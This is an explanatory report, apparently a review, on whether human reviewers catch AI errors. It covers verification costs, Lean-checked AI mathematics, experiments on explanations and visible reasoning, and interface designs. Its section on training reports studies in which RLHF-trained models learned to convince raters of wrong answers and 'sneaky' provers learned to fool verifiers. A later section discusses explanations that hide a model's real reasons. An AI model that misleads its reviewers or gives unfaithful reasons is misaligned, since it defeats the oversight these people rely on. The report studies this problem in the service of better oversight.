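| Large maze, highlighted route | Slow | Quick | Lower |
| Large maze, written directions | Slow | Slow | No clear change |
| Clear biography, highlighted words | Quick | Quick, because the reader already knows the answer | Lower |
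| Ambiguous biography, highlighted words | Uncertain | Uncertain | No reduction, perhaps an increase |

The results on hard tasks are therefore compatible, and both fit Fok and Weld's argument. The results on easy tasks are harder to explain. If explanations work by saving effort, they should not help with a biography that anyone can classify at a glance, and Zhang and colleagues expected no effect there. The results may differ because people rarely accepted wrong exits in small mazes, which left little overreliance to reduce, whereas wrong advice misled people even on the clearest biographies. The estimate for small mazes is also too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

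Zhang and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their title suggests. It rests on 14 biographies, few of them easy. The pattern was statistically significant for how often people accepted the AI's wrong answer, but not for how often they chose the right profession. Still, the kind of difficulty they studied is probably the more common one in professional work. They point out that medical images are usually similar in complexity, but the diagnosis is less clear in some than in others.

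### When a check is worth its cost

The maze experiments suggest that people check when it pays them to. For an organisation, a check pays as long as

error probability × chance of detection × loss > cost of the check

Suppose a company uses an AI to draft documents, and 5% of them contain a serious error. An error that gets through costs $2,000, and an expert who checks carefully catches 80% of the errors. Each check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.80 × $2,000 = $80. If the expert's time costs $100 an hour, it is worth spending up to 48 minutes on a check. If the company switches to a better AI that makes serious errors in only 0.5% of documents, the same check prevents an average loss of $8, which justifies less than five minutes of the expert's time.

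A better AI can therefore weaken review even if nobody becomes lazier. A 20-minute check costs $33, which is less than it was worth with the old AI but more than it is worth with the new one. If the expert cuts the check to five minutes, the chance of catching an error will probably fall too. If it falls to 40%, the check is worth $4, which pays for less than two and a half minutes of the expert's time.

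The company may still be better off, because errors get through in 0.5% of documents with the new AI and no review, compared with 1% with the old AI and careful review. Fok and Weld make a similar point about a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is reasonable, even though it will occasionally be wrong. They also ask whether a much more accurate AI should work alone, since it is naive to think that a person who trusts it blindly is overseeing it.

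Some documents may still need a long check even if the average one doesn't. If an error in a particular contract would cost $200,000, checking it is worth $800, or eight hours of the expert's time, even with the better AI. The total number of errors also depends on volume. A company that uses the better AI without review for ten times as many documents will let through five times as many errors as before.

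The formula also leaves out correct outputs that the expert wrongly rejects. If the expert rejects 2% of the correct documents and each wrongful rejection causes $500 of unnecessary work, this costs about $10 per document with either AI. With the old AI, the check still prevents about $70 of loss. With the new one, the $10 exceeds the $8 benefit, so the check loses money even if the expert works for free.

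The person deciding how carefully to check rarely does this calculation for the whole organisation. If Cigna's doctors wrongly denied a claim, the patient bore most of the loss. A reviewer who gains nothing by catching an error, but is held responsible for a backlog, will stop checking long before the 48 minutes are up. Organisations also learn the error rate mainly by checking. If they check less because the AI has been accurate, they may not notice when an update or a new kind of case makes it less accurate.

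### Proofs that a computer can check

Instead of shortening checks, experts can reduce the effort they take, and mathematics has gone furthest in doing this. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its software accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) writes that AI has made it possible for mathematicians to check their own papers this way, and gives instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model.

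On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. The time a mathematician needs to check one manuscript by hand could easily cost more.

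OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. None of the three came with Lean code, and Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. Leech and colleagues count another 14 manuscripts that needed repairs, which they call normal for research at this level.

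About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that Lean establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

The post illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A short, natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a statement that is accidentally easier than the real theorem may have a valid proof.

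OpenAI's release contains a simpler kind of mismatch. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI supplied the code to accompany the papers and did not claim that it always covered the main theorem. But a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have wrongly assumed that it did.

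For a mathematician who knows Lean, comparing the statements is usually easy and takes far less work than checking the whole proof. It gets harder when Lean's standard library lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Xena found that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

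Running the check can also require a more powerful computer than the expert has. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the statements for the OpenAI papers, though the work is feasible and Xena saw no reason to expect failures. Seven Lean specialists make a related argument about pace in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They welcome a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

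### Asking authors to explain their proofs

A correct proof may be of little use if nobody understands it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions, published all submissions under their authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work.

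The video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and the author must be visible. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The rule shifts some of the work of review to the author. Explaining a proof takes little extra work for someone who understands it and a lot for someone who doesn't. The committee needs the help because STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Even if only one member read each paper, the committee's 99 members would have about 17 papers each, and watching every video would take more than 550 hours.

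A good talk is evidence that the author understands the paper, but only indirect evidence that the paper is correct, since an author can fluently explain a proof that contains a sign error. Reviewers also can't ask a recorded speaker questions, so someone could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Lean complements the video because it can check whether a proof is correct even if no person understands it. The committee calls the rules experiments and will not have results until after the conference.

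Neither covers everything that matters about a paper. When mathematicians accused OpenAI of breaking academic norms in an earlier paper, the company told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the results' correctness (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). Lean cannot check whether a paper treats earlier researchers fairly, which is a separate question from correctness.

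### Code, citations and prose

Software also has automatic checks, but they usually prove less. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Suppose an AI writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function passes tests for 2023, 2024 and even 2000, but gets 2100 wrong. A formal proof would cover every year, not just the ones somebody thought to test.

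Somebody also has to decide what the right results are, much as somebody has to confirm the formal statement of a theorem. If the AI writes both the program and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and every test will pass. A reviewer can often save time by reading the tests before the code, to check that they match what the program is supposed to do and include the awkward cases. If they don't, passing them is weak evidence that the program is correct, and the reviewer has to add tests or read the code.

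For a legal citation, a computer can easily confirm that a case exists and that a quotation appears in it. A lawyer still has to establish whether the judgment supports the argument, whether a later court overruled it, and whether it applies to the client's facts. Answering these questions can take much longer than looking up the case, and the last one may have no certain answer. The Einstein example works only because the passage comes from a trusted source and answers exactly the question asked.

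Confirming that a cited paper exists does not show whether it has been retracted. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher, and his team asked ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The chatbot referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The papers were real, so a reader had to open the paper's page and notice the retraction to catch the problem.

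Ordinary prose is harder still to check, because much of what makes it good or bad can't be verified by looking up a single claim. Suppose an AI summarises a 60-page medical file and links each sentence to its source page. A doctor can check any sentence within a minute. But if the AI left out an allergy, no link leads to it, and the doctor can find the omission only by searching the file.

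## Do explanations and visible reasoning help reviewers find errors?

AI systems often give reasons for their answers, and many chatbots also display *visible reasoning*, the working text that a language model writes before it answers. This extra text could expose a mistake to a reviewer, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Most experiments have found that it makes people agree with the AI more but does little or nothing to help them catch its errors. A few kinds of explanation have helped more.

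### Equally good arguments for right and wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reported an influential early result. Riedl and Weidmann, and Guo and colleagues, later reanalysed its data. Online workers decided whether reviews of beers and books were mostly positive, or answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. About 100 people did each version of each task. In the simplest version with AI help, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other versions added an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and an argument of at most two sentences for the logic questions.

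The explanations did not significantly improve results on any task. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% of the time when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. These averages don't show that explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often in both cases.

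The design of the logic questions may explain this result. Bansal and colleagues condensed explanations for the correct answers from a preparation book, and wrote arguments for the wrong answers to match the book's tone and brevity. Reviewers therefore couldn't tell whether an answer was right from how polished its argument was, and finding the flaw in a bad argument took much the same reasoning as answering the question.

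Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, by showing them arguments for its two most likely answers. This worked, but people's overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to notice when the AI was confident and wrong.

### Explanations compared with sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations written by ChatGPT. They gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

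| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| People's overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of both. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant.

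Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question for the AI if the answer had no explanation or sources, compared with 28% if it had an explanation. That is worrying for a review because follow-up questions are one way to discover mistakes.

Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The improvement was modest, and 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. People rejected 37% of the wrong answers when they opened a link and 24% when they didn't. Part of that difference may be because careful people open more links. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which chatbot users can't take for granted.

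Whether to show an explanation next to the sources depends on what the review is for. People rejected 32% of wrong answers when they saw only the sources and 23% when they also saw an explanation, so sources alone are better for stopping errors. But people also accepted fewer right answers with sources alone. If they behaved the same with a more accurate AI, showing both would give better overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

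Sources also take longer to use than explanations. In Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 80 online workers judged whether difficult factual claims were true. They were right 59% of the time without help, 74% with a ChatGPT explanation and 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim and the passages two and a half, so the explanation looked like the better tool.

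But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people were right 35% of the time with its explanation, 49% with no help and 54% with the passages. Those who saw the explanation had saved time by relying on it instead of the evidence. The study had only 16 people in each group and used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, but a more accurate model's remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to spot.

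### Contradictions, bad logic and false premises

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers visibly contradicted themselves. One supported the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred by chance in three particular questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

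Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) looked at logic more directly in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to rate the truth of statements from 1 to 5, then showed them an AI's verdict, which was sometimes deliberately wrong, and let them revise their ratings. Some people saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

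A wrong verdict on a news headline, given without a reason, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, perhaps partly because an honest explanation often confirms what someone already thinks, which leaves less room to change.

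Danry and colleagues then separated logically valid explanations from invalid ones. An explanation is valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is correct. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid, which roughly cancelled the belief a deceptive explanation had added. Invalid logic made no significant difference when the AI called a true headline false. These results come from only 28 headlines.

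Reviewers can find a contradiction or a bad inference by reading an AI's explanation, but they usually can't find a false premise that way. Suppose an AI recommends approving a loan because the applicant has held the same job for six years, when the real figure is six months. The argument is sensible, so a reviewer can find the error only by opening the application. If newer models write more coherent explanations, there will be fewer contradictions to find, but reviewers will still need independent evidence to catch false premises.

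Fluency can mislead for a related reason. Someone who explains a subject clearly and in detail often knows it well, since bluffing at length is hard, but a language model can write just as fluently for a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues produced their explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, using the same request for right and wrong answers. They point out that people without the expertise or willingness to examine an explanation will judge it by superficial features, such as how well it reads.

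### When the reviewer knows something the AI does not

Human review is often most valuable when the reviewer has information the AI lacks. A nurse may have spoken to the patient, or a manager may have met the job applicant. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether visible reasoning helps people use such information.

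Their 752 participants played hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, they and the AI saw the same two scores for each candidate, education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI did not have this score. In every round, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation, while two others watched a short or long version of the AI's reasoning appear word by word.

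With the personality score, people should have overruled the AI more often, and they did. But those who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more, in 81.3% of decisions with the short version and 81.7% with the long one, compared with 77.3% for people who saw none. The score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Neither making people decide first nor shortening the reasoning prevented the effect.

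Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning led people to use less of what they knew themselves. People who saw the reasoning improved less partly because they had less room to improve. In the first 20 rounds, when the AI was the better judge, they followed it slightly more and did slightly better. Their higher agreement with the AI in the second half is more direct evidence for the conclusion, because by then they had an important fact that the AI lacked.

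The reasoning was also tidier than a model's raw working text, because the researchers had condensed it into one or three lines of thought that each led to the final recommendation. Many chatbots display similar summaries, but text with more doubts and abandoned ideas might affect people differently.

### Radiologists with three kinds of AI advice

The most encouraging recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

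| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI's diagnosis (first on the list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.)

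Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with no explanation, as the last row of the table shows. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also received better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis.

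The researchers tried to account for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they analysed only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in all three forms, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this analysis excludes cases in which the AI's help may have mattered most.

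An organisation could reasonably conclude from this study that step-by-step reasoning is a better format than a list. The study is much weaker evidence that reasoning helps experts catch errors, because GPT-4 made only four wrong diagnoses in that format. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so their review did not improve on its advice in these cases.

### How an explanation narrows the search

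Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed the AI's first choice in most cases where it was wrong, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named possibilities looks complete, so the reader chooses among them and forgets to ask what is missing. They cite research on diagrams of possible causes, in which longer lists made it seem more strongly that nothing had been left out.

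An explanation can also change which answers people doubt without helping them tell which are wrong. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI guessed from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. The AI highlighted either words about the job, such as "research", or words about gender, such as "she". People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when it highlighted gender, apparently because they suspected bias, but their decisions to overrule it were no more accurate.

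One possible remedy is to show arguments both for and against a claim. When Si and colleagues did this with arguments generated by ChatGPT, people accepted fewer wrong conclusions than when they saw a single explanation, but overall they were no more accurate than people who read the Wikipedia passages. Some of the arguments were also poor. One claim was, correctly, that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it counted proposed missions as visits and used the figure of 14 moons as evidence against "more than 13". A reader who knows nothing about Neptune can catch the second mistake, but when both arguments are plausible, the reader still has to look for evidence.

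### Reasons that give the reviewer nothing to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they allow verification, which suggests that explanations should help least with open-ended judgments. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested one such judgment in a field experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 real competition proposals should advance. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), reports that 72 of the 228 evaluators were experts, that the AI was GPT-4 and that the proposals concerned health equity.

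Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when it advised rejection. They made better decisions than evaluators without AI, whether they saw only the recommendation or also a rationale for it. Adding the rationale made them even more likely to follow the recommendation but did not further improve their decisions.

A newer version of the research is less favourable to rationales. It found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. People who saw rationales were more likely to follow mistaken advice to reject a proposal and less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The two versions differ on whether recommendations with rationales were better than no AI, but neither found that adding rationales brought any improvement.

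The researchers judged decisions against those of an independent expert panel, so "mistaken" here means that the panel disagreed. Nobody, including the reviewers, knows which proposals would have succeeded. Suppose the AI's rationale is that a project will be hard to expand to other countries. This objection sounds serious but could apply to almost any early project, and no document in the file can settle it, so the reviewer has no quick way to find out whether the AI is right.

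In such cases, it may be safer for an organisation to show reviewers the recommendation without the rationale, or to ask the AI for specific facts that reviewers can check. "The applicant has not tested the device on patients" is more useful than "the evidence base appears immature", because a reviewer could disprove it from the applicant's file.

### Training models to convince people

Training can make the problem worse. Developers train many language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds they prefer. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers, which probably helps explain why chatbots so often give reasons without being asked.

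When raters cannot tell whether an answer is correct, training rewards whatever they believe to be correct. A model can then earn a better rating either by solving the problem or by making a wrong solution look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared people's judgments of a model's answers with the known correct answers, before and after RLHF training. After training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems. The model had become better at convincing people without becoming better at the tasks. The researchers used standard training methods and had not asked the model to deceive anyone or designed a faulty reward to provoke this.

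This matters for review because the people who rate answers in training do much the same job as those who later approve them at work. If both rely on the same superficial signs of quality, training will have favored answers that get past reviewers. Reviewers can then catch a smaller share of errors even though they work as carefully as before.

Models can also be trained to write answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school maths problems with known answers to train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a written solution was correct. They then trained a larger model in two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. As they repeated the process, the verifier had to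 learn to recognise the tricks in the sneaky solutions.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, even though the training had used a small model in place of human judges. Training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow, so an accurate model does not automatically write explanations that are easy to review.

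The two studies differ mainly in what the training rewarded. Training could reward Wen and colleagues' model for a wrong answer that people believed, but it rewarded Kirchner and colleagues' helpful model only for correct answers. Rewarding only correct answers requires problems with known answers, so it suits maths and some programming much better than choosing promising innovations. The sneaky solutions also show that the same method can produce text that is harder to judge, depending on what the developer rewards.

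### Reasoning that may not have produced the answer

Even a clear and sensible explanation may not describe how the AI reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine thought its explanations described at least partly accurately how it had worked. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed. Neither users nor developers can easily tell from the text whether an explanation describes what the AI did.

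The experiments show that an explanation can be only loosely connected to the answer it supports. Kim and colleagues chose the answers first and then had ChatGPT justify them. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 complete sentences that began "This is false because" for statements they knew to be true. A reader who took these explanations as a record of how the AI decided would have been wrong every time, even when the answer was right.

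An explanation doesn't have to reflect how the AI reached its answer if the reviewer can check the answer directly. A highlighted route through a maze is just as easy to check if the AI found the exit by another method, and a doctor can compare an AI's description of a scan with the scan itself. The difference matters when the reviewer cannot check the answer and tries to judge the process instead. For example, an AI might reject a job applicant because of their age but cite their lack of experience. If the applicant does lack experience, a reviewer could confirm every sentence of the explanation without discovering the problem.

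Visible reasoning may not include everything that affects a model's answer, even though it seems closer to the process because the model writes it before the answer. Kim and colleagues cite studies that found language models' explanations often do not match the process behind their answers. Spitzer and colleagues, who studied radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning, warn that such explanations do little to help verify how a model reasoned.

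Visible reasoning can still give a reviewer good reason to investigate, for example if it mentions a guess, an ignored instruction or a missing document. Reasoning that looks faultless is much weaker evidence that the output is correct, because the step that went wrong may not appear in it.

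## Which features of the interface make people check more carefully?

Explanations and visible reasoning do not reliably expose errors, so designers have also tried changing what a reviewer must do before approving. They can ask for the reviewer's own answer first, put the evidence beside each claim, or make approving as much work as rejecting. Some of these features help people tell wrong outputs from right ones, but others only make people more cautious, so they reject more good output too.

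### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

People who see the AI's answer first may look at the evidence with that answer already in mind. *Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before accepting an answer, for example by asking them to record their own judgment first. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" prompt doctors to reconsider their first impressions.

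Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the plain versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, people had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

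When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the plain versions and 48% in the forcing versions. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time in the plain versions and 27% in the forcing versions. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no reason here to prefer asking people for a first judgment over simply making them wait.

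Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% in the plain versions and 57% with forcing. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% where the AI was right. Forcing therefore made people somewhat more cautious, but it raised accuracy on wrong suggestions much more than it lowered accuracy on right ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by almost four percentage points, and forcing would make sense only if the organisation cared much more about missed errors than about wrongful rejections.

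People rated the forcing versions as more complex than the plain ones, at 2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others on the full task of choosing both the ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. On finding the ingredient alone, both groups gained nearly the same amount.

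Later results are mixed. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who decided first still gave too little weight to information that only they had, and cognitive forcing did not help in one trial with physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

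Recording the reviewer's first judgment also creates a risk if the AI can read it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that doctors' views can lead the AI to give bad advice as well as good. A reviewer who wants a second opinion should therefore get the AI's answer before telling it their own.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that the evidence for cognitive forcing comes from single decisions, whereas much AI output is now long. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asking 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to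 consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some got no questions.

People missed the fewest errors with the assumptions questions and the most with the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In an adjusted analysis in the same paper, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. The headline result, that assumptions questions work best, is therefore hard to rely on. Interviews with 12 other people gave more reason to think the questions can prompt checking, because the questions often led them to go back to source documents they had skipped.

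### Links from claims to evidence

A link to the exact passage behind a claim makes the claim easier to check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw sources relied less on wrong answers and no less on right ones. But most people never opened a link, so designers might do better to show the passage itself on the screen.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested which errors people catch when the evidence is in front of them. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that had supposedly come from an AI. People caught 82% of the errors where the figure had a wrong digit and about 77% of those where it came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they could see only by understanding the reporting rules. Putting the evidence next to the claim helps people find mismatches,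 but they still need to know what the evidence means.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise reports that access to source material can encourage people to evaluate AI output more critically. But reading the source material takes time, as the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues showed.

### Marks of uncertainty

Reviewers could spend their time on the AI's doubtful statements if these were marked, and a simple way to mark them is to show how confident the AI is. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in one of their plain versions, which showed a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure. People did not do significantly better with it than with the explanation alone.

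Another way to encourage careful checking is to highlight doubtful words. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested this on about 400 people, who answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and could then change their answers. The advice was right about half the time. One group saw words in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability. Another saw a reminder to verify the information. A third saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it. The table covers cases where the AI's advice differed from the person's first answer.

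| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% |
| With highlights | 52% | 38% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Highlights reduced reliance on wrong advice by 18 percentage points and on right advice by 14. The second drop was not statistically significant, but the pattern looks much more like general caution than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. People also spent longer on the advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful.

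One likely reason is that a low probability doesn't always mean a statement is doubtful. A model may split its probability between "admitted" and "hospitalised" when both are true, and it may give a high probability to the wrong dose. Highlights would be more useful if they marked claims the AI could not match to the record, but this experiment did not test that.

Leaving the answer implicit had a similar drawback. In a second task, people estimated the number of objects in a picture and had to finish the AI's calculation themselves. They used good advice in 67% of cases, compared with 91% when the AI stated the answer, and bad advice in 57%, compared with 85%. Many apparently decided the advice wasn't worth the effort of finishing the calculation.

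The AI can also withhold an answer when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with clinicians in which the message "the model defers to you" replaced the AI's wrong predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which people miss something that is there. The researchers knew which predictions were wrong, but an AI relying on its own uncertainty would sometimes withhold right answers and show wrong ones.

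### One recommendation or competing alternatives

Doctors sometimes guard against a hasty diagnosis by ruling out an alternative. An AI could supply the alternative, but neither the list of five diagnoses that radiologists saw nor the paired arguments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment significantly improved people's accuracy.

Reviewers may check more carefully if the AI produces several answers separately and the interface shows where they differ. If one answer gives a dose of 5 mg and another gives 50 mg, the reviewer knows what to look up. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that inconsistencies between responses can reduce overreliance, and suggest using software to find and highlight them. But agreement would prove little, because every answer could contain the same mistake. Reviewers would also have more to read if the screen displayed every answer in full.

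### Defaults, effort and required reasons

People often treat text already on the screen as the starting point. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, one participant said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." Accepting a suggestion took less effort than replacing it, and many people were willing to keep text they only loosely agreed with.

Beck and colleagues varied how much work it took to reject an output. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others could move on. Those who had to enter a correction missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. The extra work mainly made people more likely to accept a figure, whether it was right or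 wrong.

Many review tools let reviewers approve an output with one click but require them to fill in a form to reject it. An organisation could remove the form, but then nobody would learn why reviewers reject outputs. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of design advice, recommends offering specific corrections to choose from, because choosing takes less effort than writing. An organisation could also require a reason for both approvals and rejections.

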